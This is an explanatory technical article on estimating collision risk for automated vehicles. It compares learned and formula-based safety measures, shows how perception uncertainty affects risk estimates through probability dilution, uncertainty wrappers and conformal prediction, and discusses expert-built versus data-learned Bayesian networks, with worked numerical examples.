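At a crossing, the assumption looks wrong at first. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the crossing point and another car is approaching from the side, both at 10 m/s. If the other car is 10 m from the crossing point, it passes one second before the ego vehicle arrives. If it is 20 m away, they collide. The cars are therefore closer together in the safe case, with a straight-line distance of 22 m, than in the dangerous one, where it is 28 m.

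GSSM can handle this because the context includes the direction to the other vehicle, measured relative to the direction in which the two are closing. On a collision course at constant velocity, this angle stays the same as the gap shrinks. The network can therefore compare the encounter with others on a similar course, where a smaller gap does mean less time to react.

However, distance doesn't show how difficult a collision is to avoid. Cheng and colleagues found that pedestrians often come close to cars in situations that are easy to resolve, which makes it hard to identify the dangerous ones with TTC. A measure of unusual closeness might work better if such approaches are common in its training data. Jiao and colleagues' 2024 study left pedestrians and cyclists for future work.

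Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that how unusual a situation is doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Two cars squeezing past each other at walking pace may be unusually close without much danger. Conversely, if drivers on a motorway typically follow at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, GSSM gives that gap a score of 0. The RSS minimum-distance formula, with the same settings as in the earlier example, would require 39 m even if both cars can brake at 8 m/s². GSSM measures safety against what drivers normally do, so it can't detect a bad habit that most of them share.

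### Learning from comparisons

Li and colleagues proposed an alternative in July 2026. Their method learns from crashes and near-crashes but doesn't need a risk value for each moment, only pairs of moments in which one is riskier than the other. They form these pairs in three ways:

- **Within an event.** A moment closer to the impact is riskier than an earlier one.
- **Between events.** A moment from a crash or near-crash is riskier than one from normal driving.
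- **With an altered copy.** A moment becomes riskier if the software reduces the gap, raises the closing speed, narrows the sideways clearance or enlarges a vehicle.

A neural network gives each moment a score *R*. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

p(A is riskier than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

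If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is riskier is 0.73. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order, so it is 0.31 if A is riskier and 1.31 if B is. Training changes the network to reduce this error. A pair within an event counts more if its two members are further apart in time, because their order is more certain.

Comparisons alone don't determine the scores' absolute values, since adding 100 to every score would leave the differences unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore pull the scores at the moment of impact towards a fixed high value and penalise earlier moments that score too close to that value.

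They trained the network on 180 crash and near-crash sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, which gave about 10,000 pairs per training run. Its inputs were the same basic motion features GSSM uses, including the spacing. They tested it on held-out 100-Car events and on SHRP2 crashes, which were not used in training.

In the table, "silent when safe" is the share of safe sequences without an alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch 90 to 100% of the dangerous sequences. The warning time is the longest mean warning time that each measure achieved with at least 90% of its alarms justified.

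| Measure | 100-Car: silent when safe | 100-Car: warning | SHRP2 crashes: silent when safe | SHRP2 crashes: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 3.3 s | 52.0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 2.9 s | 44.2% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 3.5 s | 45.0% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 3.5 s | 76.5% | 2.6 s |
| Learning from comparisons | 97.1% | 4.3 s | 85.9% | 6.0 s |

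Time advantage is the expected time between two road users passing the same point, and the emergency index measures how hard they must manoeuvre to stay apart. GSSM was no better than these formulas on the 100-Car events but far better on the SHRP2 crashes. The new method did best on both sets. Its lead over GSSM on the SHRP2 crashes comes from tests that require a system to catch nearly every crash. When systems had to catch only 90% of crashes, both methods had a precision of about 93.7%.

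The long warning times should be interpreted with some caution. A mean warning of 6 s comes well before most people would see a reason to act. The pairs between events train the network to rate every moment of a dangerous sequence as riskier than every moment of a safe one, even several seconds before anything goes wrong. Li and colleagues also excluded hard braking from the safe sequences, so the network may partly have learned how they selected the recordings. A safe sequence could be as short as 2 s, while the dangerous 100-Car sequences began at least 4.5 s before impact, which left more time for an alarm to go off. A test on hours of continuous driving would show how many false alarms come with the early warnings.

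The method also relies on crash labels, because someone had to find the events and mark the time of impact or closest approach. When Li and colleagues trained on one kind of comparison at a time, the kinds that used these labels worked best. With 60% of the training events, training on pairs within an event reached 90.9% on the "silent when safe" measure, and training on pairs between events reached 89.6%. Training on altered copies, which requires no knowledge of the outcome, levelled off at about 61%.

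Simulated traffic was a poor substitute for real events, as training on it alone gave a result of about 20%. Adding simulated events to a small set of real ones raised the result from 70.8% to about 83.5%, but the benefit almost disappeared once more real data were available.

Comparisons can also improve an existing measure. Fine-tuning GSSM on pairs within events raised its 100-Car result only from 82.8% to 83.2%. Combining GSSM with the emergency index, using comparisons to set their weights, raised the result to 96.1%. That is close to the result of the network trained from scratch, and engineers can still see how much each measure contributes to an alarm.

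## What happens to the risk estimate when perception is uncertain?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that gaps, speeds and types of road user were known exactly. In practice, the ego vehicle's software has to estimate them from camera images, radar echoes and laser scans. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) treats perception as measurement with its own uncertainty. Schneider and colleagues think researchers still need to explore how this uncertainty affects risk estimates.

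Perception can go wrong in four ways:

- **Noisy position or speed.** The car ahead is 20 m away, but the radar measures 19 m.
- **Wrong class.** The software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and expects much slower movement.
- **Missed object.** A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, but the software detects nobody.
- **Input unlike the training data.** The camera shows something that was absent from the training images, such as an overturned lorry. Any of the other three errors may follow.

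Neural networks also make mistakes on familiar kinds of input. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) explains that they tend to be wrong but highly confident when the input is unfamiliar.

The classes of risk model differ in which errors they can represent:

| Model | Noisy position or speed | Wrong class | Missed object | Unfamiliar input |
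|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or rule | With a safety margin | By assuming the most dangerous class | Only by assuming hidden road users | No |
| Bayesian network | As probabilities of different values | As probabilities of different classes | With a variable for "present but not detected" | Only with a variable for it and known error rates |
| Path prediction | As a spread of positions | As a mixture with one prediction per class | Only by adding hidden road users | No |
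| Decision tree or forest | On average, if the training data had the same noise | On average, if the training data had the same errors | No | No |
| Neural network on images | Learned from examples | Needs no explicit class | Needs no list of objects, but may overlook the same person | Partly, if several runs or networks disagree |

### Uncertain evidence in a network, a tree and a rule

In the earlier pedestrian network, the risk after the report "facing the road" was 0.064 near a crossing and 0.018 elsewhere. Suppose the road markings are worn and the car is only 70% sure there is a crossing. Before the report, the probability that the person intends to cross is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225. The report multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 0.54. The collision risk is then 0.54 × 0.10 + 0.46 × 0.001 = 0.054.

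The report that the person is facing the road raises the probability of a crossing from 70% to 79%, because people face the road more often near a crossing. Averaging the two earlier risks with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 ignores this change and gives 0.050, which is slightly too low.

The meaning of "70% sure" matters more. The calculation treats 70% as the final probability of a crossing, but a detector's score could instead mean that such an image is 7/3 times as likely at a crossing as elsewhere. If only 20% of pedestrians are near a crossing, Bayes' rule then gives a 37% probability of a crossing, and the risk after the report is 0.040. Engineers therefore need to know whether the score already accounts for how common crossings are.

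A decision tree's estimate can change much more abruptly. The tree in the earlier example gave a risk of 3% for a TTC of 2 s or more and 72% below that. If the true TTC is 2.1 s but the sensors measure 1.9 s, the tree gives 72% instead of 3%. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the same problem in a tree that estimates how reliable a pedestrian detector is. That tree's estimate can change sharply when a pedestrian's distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 m.

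Trees that send each situation down several branches with different weights made the transitions smoother, as did random forests. Forests gave the most promising estimates, but they were harder to interpret than a single tree and took more computation. A weighted tree with eight levels may combine up to 256 end groups for a single estimate.

Another option is to feed the tree a distribution instead of a single value, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) calls forward uncertainty propagation. If the measured TTC is 2.1 s with a standard deviation of 0.2 s, there is a 31% chance that the true value is below 2 s. The average risk is 0.31 × 0.72 + 0.69 × 0.03 = 0.24. This works if the tree learned from accurate values. If its training data contained the same noise, the 3% and 72% already include the noise's average effect, so the calculation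 counts it twice.

A fixed rule needs a safety margin to allow for measurement error. In the RSS example, two cars that can both brake at 8 m/s² need a gap of 26.25 m. If the measured gap has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the rule must require 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.2 m more for a 99% probability that the true gap is long enough. With a standard deviation of 3 m, perhaps in fog, it must require 7 m more. Errors in the measured speeds need a margin as well.

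### Why worse sensing can lower the computed risk

Worse sensing can lower the estimated collision probability and so make the car less cautious, whereas with a safety margin it always makes the car more cautious. Suppose another car will overlap the ego vehicle if it ends up anywhere in a zone 4 m long, and its predicted position is at the centre of that zone. If the standard deviation of the prediction is 1 m, the probability of overlap is 95%. If worse sensors raise the standard deviation to 10 m, the probability falls to 16%, even though the predicted position is the same.

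If the predicted position is outside the zone, the probability first rises with the noise and then falls:

| Standard deviation | Predicted position at the centre | Predicted position 5 m from the centre | Upper bound, 5 m from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 m | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| 10 m | 16% | 14% | 38% |
| 50 m | 3% | 3% | 48% |

Satellite operators know this effect as probability dilution. Collision probabilities originated in orbital mechanics, according to *MoCCA* (2026), which applies them to automated driving. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains that the positions that count as a collision form a bounded region, so a wide enough distribution of possible positions always puts most of its probability outside that region. If the uncertainty about the distance between two satellites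 is ten times their combined size, the calculated chance of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even when they are on a collision course.

The 16% in the driving example may be right. If other cars are equally likely to be anywhere on the road beforehand, about 16% of those that this poor sensor places at the centre really are in the zone. The low figure would also be right if the spread came from the other driver's freedom to speed up or slow down. But a planner could wrongly treat a low figure as a sign of safety when it mostly reflects poor data. With this sensor and an alarm threshold of 20%, the alarm could never sound, even for a car certain to hit the ego vehicle.

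Lowering the threshold has limited benefit when uncertainty is large. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA team treats satellite encounters as high-risk if the computed probability is above 0.00044. When the uncertainty is 20 times the satellites' combined size, this threshold catches 64.8% of impending collisions, and above about 34 times it catches none.

Dilution is probably less severe for cars, since their sensors can usually locate a nearby vehicle to within much less than its length. It matters more in bad weather and for predictions several seconds ahead, where the spread of possible positions can reach many metres.

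### Upper bounds and repeated measurements

One remedy is to replace the bounded collision zone with an unbounded one that contains it. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) does this for a robot moving among people, by counting every position beyond a straight line as a collision. In the example, the line runs along the near edge of the zone, 3 m from the predicted position. This gives an upper bound on the collision probability:

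p(collision) ≤ 1 − Φ(distance to the near edge ÷ standard deviation)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard Gaussian below *x*. In the last column of the table, this bound rises towards 50% as the noise grows, so poor data can no longer make the car outside the zone look safe. But a planner that used the bound for every blurred shape in fog would hardly let its own vehicle move.

An upper bound on the collision probability can still be diluted. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle's outline with overlapping circles, which slightly enlarges it, so the simplified shape can't lower the estimate. But the enlarged collision zone is finite, so a wide enough spread will still dilute the probability.

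Balch and colleagues recommend that satellite operators not use collision probability. Instead, the operator calculates a region around each object that contains its true position with a chosen level of confidence, and moves the satellite if the regions overlap. Larger errors make the regions larger, so they can only lead to more caution. Larger errors also can only lead to more caution in set-based verification of a car's planned path.

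Combining measurements over time reduces the noise. The average of 25 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 10 m, has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √25 = 2 m. This raises the probability of overlap for the car at the centre of the zone from 16% to 68%. But averaging can't remove an error that all the measurements share. If a misaligned radar places every car half a metre too far to the left, the average of 1,000 measurements will still be off by that half metre.

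Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured how much repeated images of a traffic sign reduce misclassification. They added effects such as rain, darkness and dirt to series of ten images of German signs, and a neural network misclassified 7.89% of the images. Taking a majority vote over all the images so far in each series lowered the average error to 5.57%, and the error after the tenth image was 3.69%.

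If the errors were independent, ten agreeing images would leave almost no doubt, since multiplying ten error probabilities of 8% gives about one in a hundred billion. Groß and colleagues found that such multiplication led to highly overconfident estimates, because every image in a series can share a source of error, such as dirt on the lens.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The study by Groß and colleagues extended the uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. A wrapper is separate software that estimates how likely a network's output is to be wrong, without examining the network's inner workings. It covers errors from the network's own limits, from poor input and from use outside the intended conditions:

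1. The wrapper measures factors that affect image quality, such as rain, darkness and motion blur.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to sort images into groups with similar error rates.
3. On data not used to build the tree, engineers count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
4. A scope check estimates the chance that the network is operating outside its intended conditions, for example because GPS places the car in another country.

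Suppose the network makes no errors on a group of 200 images. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound on its error rate is still 3.4%, because a network with that error rate would classify all 200 images correctly by luck once in 1,000 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.7% requires nearly 1,000 images without an error.

Groß and colleagues added information from earlier images, such as how often the neural network had already given the same answer. For 65.9% of cases, their wrapper could then guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. A Bayesian network could use this figure as the detector's error rate in the current conditions, instead of an average over all weather.

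The guarantee applies only to conditions that the calibration data represent. Groß and colleagues used only images from within the intended scope and left out the scope check, so their results don't cover unfamiliar inputs. Bounds like the one in the 200-image example also assume independent samples, but the calibration images came from only 392 recorded series, each copied 28 times with different simulated conditions. The true confidence level is therefore probably below 99.9%.

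### Dropout and ensembles

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Strickland and colleagues did this with dropout, running the same images through a network many times with different connections switched off. An ensemble instead uses several networks trained separately for the same task.

Suppose five networks estimate the gap to the car ahead as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m for sensor noise. The total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their estimates, or 1 + 2 = 3 m². The standard deviation is therefore 1.7 m, compared with 1 m from a single network.

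Gerber and colleagues note that neither method generally comes with a statistical guarantee. In an unfamiliar scene, repeated dropout runs can all give the same wrong answer, and so can the networks in an ensemble. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) adds that sampling methods such as dropout are overconfident if they don't account for noise in the data.

In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) note that the planning and control parts of autonomous systems usually ignore uncertainty from perception. They passed this uncertainty on to the control networks of a simulated drone that had to fly through a series of gates. The perception network processed each image 32 times with dropout, and five control networks processed each result, giving 160 outputs per image. With the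 gates moderately displaced, the drone passed 19.77 gates on average, compared with 17.67 without dropout in perception. However, its stated uncertainty became less accurate, with calibration error rising from 0.0013 to 0.0070, which shows that good performance isn't evidence of good calibration. Each average comes from only 18 flights, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

### Conformal prediction

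Conformal prediction adds a range or set of possible answers to any model's output. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that, like an uncertainty wrapper, it works from outside the model and can provide a statistical guarantee.

Suppose engineers have 99 recordings in which they know the true gap. They calculate the size of the network's error in each and find the 90th smallest, which is 0.8 m. Every new estimate then gets a range of ±0.8 m, so an estimated gap of 20 m becomes 19.2 to 20.8 m. The risk model can use the lower end to give a cautious estimate. When the network classifies an object, the result might be the set "pedestrian or cyclist", and the risk model can calculate the risk for both and use the higher one.

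A presentation by ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse, states the guarantee as:

p(true value is in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, α is 0.1, so the range contains the true gap at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate and its errors are not Gaussian. It requires only that new cases come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. The guarantee therefore fails if the car drives into fog and the calibration recordings contain none.

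Even in the right conditions, the 90% is an average. If a tenth of all driving is at night, the range could contain the true gap 94% of the time by day and only 54% at night. The coverage also depends on which calibration recordings the engineers collected. With 99 recordings, coverage typically varies by about three percentage points around 90%, a problem that *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses. Coverage of 90% is rarely enough for safety, and 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 recordings.

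### Carrying uncertainty through to a collision probability

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, carried uncertainty from perception through to the risk estimate. In their simulation, the ego vehicle crosses a junction without traffic lights while another vehicle goes straight on, turns left or turns right. The software works in four steps:

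1. It tracks the other vehicle with one filter for each manoeuvre and calculates the probability of each manoeuvre.
2. It predicts a path for each manoeuvre, with a spread around every future position.
3. It adds the variance of the ego vehicle's own position to that of the other vehicle. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 m, for example, the combined figure is 0.5 m.
4. It finds the moment of closest approach and calculates an upper bound on the collision probability with the same kind of formula as above.

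If the result for the most likely manoeuvre is above 1%, the ego vehicle must keep to the part of its lane that the other vehicle is not expected to enter. Xu and colleagues ran 100 trials with each version of the system and with two other planners:

| Version | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0% |
| Without position uncertainty | 5% |
| Constant-velocity prediction | 9% |
| Manoeuvre guessed at random | 29% |
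| Planner with safety margins that grow with uncertainty | 10% |
| Planner that ignores uncertainty and assumes constant velocity | 36% |

Knowing the other driver's intention mattered most. The effect of position uncertainty is harder to interpret. The researchers removed that uncertainty by giving the software nearly perfect measurements, so a smaller margin should have been enough, yet there were five collisions. The margin for position errors may also have compensated for another problem, such as too little room to brake. The full system had no collisions in 100 trials, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

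The planner with growing margins sometimes required more clearance than the width of the lane, and in 14.2% of planning cycles it found no acceptable plan. It then repeated its last workable command, which led to collisions. The full system always found a plan, but took 1.9 times as long to cross as it would have on an empty road. This slower crossing is consistent with *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, 2025), in which unreliable perception made a simulated driving agent more defensive.

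Using only the most likely manoeuvre is questionable. Suppose the other vehicle has a 55% chance of turning away harmlessly and a 45% chance of going straight on, with a collision probability of 0.42 if it goes straight. The overall risk is 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.19, but the software would consider only the harmless turn. Xu and colleagues expect the position uncertainty to grow when the manoeuvres are almost equally likely, which would make the vehicle more cautious. That reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that the risk will exceed the threshold.

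They also tested the system on small robots, using motion capture to locate them. Neither these tests nor the simulation included a vehicle that the software failed to detect.

### Missed objects and hidden areas

A model that adds up the risk from each detected object assigns no risk to an undetected pedestrian. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for example, defines risk using estimates for "all sensed objects". Wider spreads, upper bounds and conformal ranges don't help, because the model has no estimate of the pedestrian's position to apply them to.

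A Bayesian network can account for a missed pedestrian if it has a variable for whether a person is present. Suppose a pedestrian is present on 10% of the occasions when the car checks a stretch of kerb. The detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night, and never raises a false alarm (all invented numbers). If it detects nobody by day, the probability that someone is there is 0.005 ÷ 0.905 = 0.6%. At night, it is 0.04 ÷ 0.94 = 4.3%, about eight times as high, because the same detector output is much weaker evidence that the kerb is empty. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* applies a similar idea to an object detector in automated parking, with a network that combines environmental conditions with uncertainty from the data and the detector.

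Separate monitors can detect signs of a missed object. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one that examines the internal activity of a network trained to detect objects in laser scans. Activity in the network's earlier layers revealed missed objects better than activity in its last layer. Another monitor, meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, records the range of each unit's activity during training and raises an alarm when a value later falls outside that range. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every kind of error.

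Even a perfect detector can't find a child behind a parked van. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* lists blocked views and limited sensor range separately from noise, and mentions occupancy grids as one way to represent uncertainty. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied. If the sensors detect that a cell is empty, its probability falls towards zero. A cell behind the van keeps its earlier probability, so the grid doesn't mark the hidden area as empty.

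The cautious way to use this information is to assume that someone will step out of every hidden area. If a person could appear 10 m ahead, an ego vehicle that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 33 km/h or less. At 5 m, the limit is 21 km/h. A car that followed this rule would have to drive very slowly along any street lined with parked vans.

A probabilistic model can account for how rarely a person hidden by a van steps out at the wrong moment. If one van in 50 hides a person, and one in 100 of these people steps out at the wrong moment, this happens at one van in 5,000. A car that passes 100 vans on each trip would face this danger about once every 50 trips.

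## Should experts or data build the model?

Building a model involves three separate choices: which features to include, which features affect which others (the structure), and what numerical values to use. Experts can make some of these choices, and the rest can be learned from data.

| Model | Features | Structure | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC with a threshold | Experts | Laws of motion | Experts, or a chosen false-alarm rate on recorded traffic |
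| RSS | Experts | Experts, from a worst-case story | Regulators, or recorded driving |
| Bayesian network | Experts | Usually experts, sometimes data | Experts, data or both |
| Decision tree or forest | Experts list candidates and training picks among them | Data | Data |
| GSSM | Experts | Experts choose the type of curve, data do the rest | Data |
| Neural network on images | Data | Experts design the layers, data do the rest | Data |

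Someone also has to choose the labels. If an engineer calculates them with thresholds, the model learns an expert's rule, even if everything else in it comes from data.

### Asking experts for probabilities

A Bayesian network such as SINADRA's needs many probabilities. According to *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026), the table for a variable with *r* possible values, whose parents have *q*₁, *q*₂, … values, needs (*r* − 1) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … probabilities. If the variable and its three parents each have four values, the table needs 3 × 64 = 192. Experts have to supply these probabilities when data are scarce or when the model must work before enough observations exist.

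*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes how engineers did this for a medical robot. They interviewed three emergency-medicine experts, each with more than ten years of field experience, about which signs matter and how they relate. The engineers turned statements such as "almost always" into probabilities and drafted the tables. They then showed the experts how the model behaved, asked them to challenge it, and adjusted the tables by hand.

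Turning experts' words into numbers is the weak step in building a model from their knowledge. "Brakes almost always work" could mean that they work 90% or 99% of the time, and the risk of failure is ten times as high at 90%.

For long tables, engineers can ask experts for only some of the rows. With the weighted sum algorithm, experts describe one typical case for each value of each parent and assign each parent a weight. Software fills in the other rows as weighted averages. In the example above, the experts would supply at most 36 probabilities and three weights instead of 192 probabilities. But an average is never more extreme than the rows it combines, so the method can't represent rain and worn tyres being far worse together than either is alone. In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), experts instead write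 rules that software converts into tables.

Sensitivity analysis shows which of the resulting numbers to check again. Engineers can also test the experts by asking them to estimate the chance of events whose frequency the engineers already know. If events that an expert gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the expert's other estimates need correcting too.

### Revising an expert's number with data

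In the earlier pedestrian network, a person near a crossing intends to cross with probability 0.30. Suppose an expert supplied that figure, and the engineers decide that it deserves as much weight as 20 observations. It then counts as 6 people who crossed and 14 who did not. The car goes on to record 80 pedestrians near crossings, of whom 12 cross:

revised probability = (6 + 12) ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.18

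The data alone would give 0.15. The expert's judgement is represented by a beta distribution, and updating it with the data reduces its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.04. With the revised figure, the collision risk after the report "facing the road" drops from 0.064 to 0.047.

The result depends on the weight, which is itself a judgement:

| Weight of the expert's 0.30 | Revised probability | How far 12 crossings fall below the expected 24 |
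|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 0.16 | 0.8 standard deviations |
| 20 observations | 0.18 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 200 observations | 0.26 | 2.5 standard deviations |

The data in the last row would be surprising if the expert's confidence were justified. Either the expert was too sure, or the 80 pedestrians came from different conditions, such as a quiet Sunday. The engineers should find out which before they accept 0.26.

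Expert estimates matter most where there are few observations. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) had two experts help design a seven-variable network for how often a car's laser scanners and recognition software miss an object. They used no expert estimates in its probability tables, which they filled by counting cases in about 20,000 instances, recorded mostly on main roads around Stuttgart.

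Each of the 140 cells around the car, measuring 20 by 10 m, had its own table, based on about 140 instances on average. In some cells, the software appeared never to miss a fully visible object, although miss rates were higher in neighbouring cells. The experts asked for more data on the cells with no apparent misses.

Adee and colleagues point out that rare conditions, such as tunnel lighting, can also be critical for safety. If the data contain three objects in tunnel light and the software detects all three, counting gives a miss rate of zero. If an expert's estimate of 10% is weighted as 20 observations, it counts as 2 misses in 20, and adding the three detections lowers it to 2 ÷ 23, or about 9%.

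### Can data draw the arrows?

Adee and colleagues left the structure to experts partly because there are so many possible networks. Seven variables allow about 1.1 billion. Learning algorithms therefore search for a good network without trying them all. They give a network a higher score for fitting the data better and a lower score for each extra parameter.

Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 pedestrians at night and 40 of 800 by day, and the algorithm tests an arrow from darkness to missed pedestrians. Without the arrow, the network uses a single miss rate of 7%. With it, the network uses 15% at night and 5% by day, which raises the log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) by 10.3. The Bayesian information criterion, a common scoring rule, subtracts ½ ln 1,000 = 3.5 for the extra miss rate, so the algorithm keeps the arrow. With only 100 pedestrians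 in the same proportions, the gain is 1.0 and the penalty 2.3, so the algorithm would drop the arrow even though darkness affects the miss rate just as much.

As with the reversed pedestrian network, an arrow from missed pedestrians to darkness would get the same score as an arrow from darkness to missed pedestrians, but any expert knows that failing to detect a pedestrian doesn't cause darkness.

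A third variable sometimes settles the direction of the arrows. Suppose rain and worn tyres are unrelated in general but related among cars that skid, with worn tyres more likely if the road was dry. If these are the only three variables involved, the pattern fits only a network in which both arrows point to the skid. In a chain, where rain makes the road wet and a wet road makes cars skid, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict a skid once we know that the road is wet. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, so observations can't distinguish the two chains.

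*SafeRNet* (2018) learned a road-safety network from data, using 80% of 160,000 records that covered road type, weather, light and other conditions. The researchers filled gaps with values drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If they drew those values without accounting for the other variables, this would have weakened real relationships in the data and made the algorithm more likely to miss an arrow between related variables.

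Díaz de León Torres and colleagues list the bootstrap among the ways to measure confidence in a structure. This method repeats the learning on many random resamples of the data. An arrow that appears in nearly every run is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, though its direction may still be arbitrary.

*A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) compared an expert-built network for a tutoring system with networks learned from data, and concluded that combining the two approaches is feasible. The experts had already studied the same data in detail, so the comparison can't show how good their network would have been without it.

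### ReSonAte, a mixed design

*ReSonAte* divides the work between experts and simulation. Experts draw a bow-tie diagram from a hazard analysis. The left side shows threats, in this example a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. Either can lead to the event in the middle, the car approaching an obstacle too fast. The right side shows the consequence, a collision. The barriers between these events are the neural network that guides the car, which can prevent the dangerous approach, and automatic emergency braking, which can prevent the collision.

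The risk calculation multiplies the rate of each threat by the chance that every barrier fails. Suppose the car meets five threats a minute, the neural network handles 90% of them, and emergency braking handles 80% of the rest (invented numbers). The collision rate is 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1 per minute. If heavy rain cuts the two success rates to 70% and 60%, the collision rate rises to 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 per minute.

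The success rates came from simulation. For the neural network, the researchers ran 300 scenes in which a slow or stationary vehicle was the only threat. They estimated the failure rate in each condition, such as a blurred camera, as (failures + 1) ÷ (scenes + 2). This is the same kind of calculation as for the pedestrians, with a starting guess of 0.5 that counts as only two observations.

A table covering every combination of six yes-or-no camera conditions would need 64 rows. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each condition separately and multiplied the effects, which assumes the conditions occur independently. They also used the vehicle results for pedestrians, because the neural network seemed to handle both about equally well.

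The researchers then compared *ReSonAte*'s changing risk estimate with a fixed collision rate on 608 simulated drives. The changing estimate had a log likelihood of −709.8 and the fixed rate had −740.7, where a number closer to zero is better. The fixed rate had an advantage because the researchers calculated it afterwards from the collisions in those same drives. The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the changing estimate captured real differences in risk, but the improvement per drive was small. On average, *ReSonAte* gave the actual outcome of a drive only about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did.

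The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute. Below that level they were closer to the observed rates, but still far from the rates in ordinary traffic. The simulated car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, whereas drivers in the SHRP2 study had one crash every 23,000 miles. The researchers acknowledge that, with a more refined system, random scenes would rarely produce a collision, and they suggest steering the simulation towards dangerous combinations.

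The diagram has no branch for a car that leaves the road or is hit from behind, so the total excludes those risks, and more simulation wouldn't add them.

### Moving to a new place

A model built for one country or road type may need different changes elsewhere, depending on its class:

| Model | Usually carries over | Needs local work |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or rule | Laws of motion | Braking limits, response times and thresholds |
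| Bayesian network | Most arrows | Tables for local behaviour, and new variables for things like trams |
| Decision tree or forest | Definitions of the features | Splits and risk levels, which engineers refit together |
| Neural network | Much of what the early layers have learned | Later layers and the alarm threshold |

A Bayesian network is the easiest model to change one part at a time. For a country where pedestrians are more patient, engineers can revise the table for crossing intentions and keep the collision table. The earlier example needed 80 local observations for a single row. A table with 1,000 rows would need far more, especially for its rare combinations.

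In *HERMES*, Islam and Das (2026) measured how much local data a neural network needs. Their model uses roadside video to recognise conflicts between vehicles, or between vehicles and pedestrians. They trained it at one intersection with traffic lights and tested it at a similar one. The table shows the share of conflicts it detected when 5% of safe sequences set off an alarm.

| Training data | Test site | Conflicts detected |
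|---|---|---|
| First site | First site | 95.7% |
| First site | Second site | 91.5% |
| First site and 20% of the second site's training segments | Second site | 98.7% |

The added 20% is roughly 6,500 overlapping sequences of eight frames, or perhaps 15 minutes of usable video. Using more local data did not raise the detection rate further. Even reaching the 91.5% may require some local recordings, because an alarm threshold that gives 5% false alarms at one site may give a different rate at another.

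This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than predicting crashes in a new city. A sequence counted as a conflict if TTC fell below 3 s while the road users were within 5 m of each other (3 m if one was a pedestrian). Islam and Das removed TTC from the inputs but kept distance and relative speed, and TTC is distance divided by relative speed. The same rule defined conflicts at both sites, and the model was given the same frames that the rule had labelled. The study therefore measured how well a network recognises a fixed rule at a new site, not whether the rule identifies danger equally well there.

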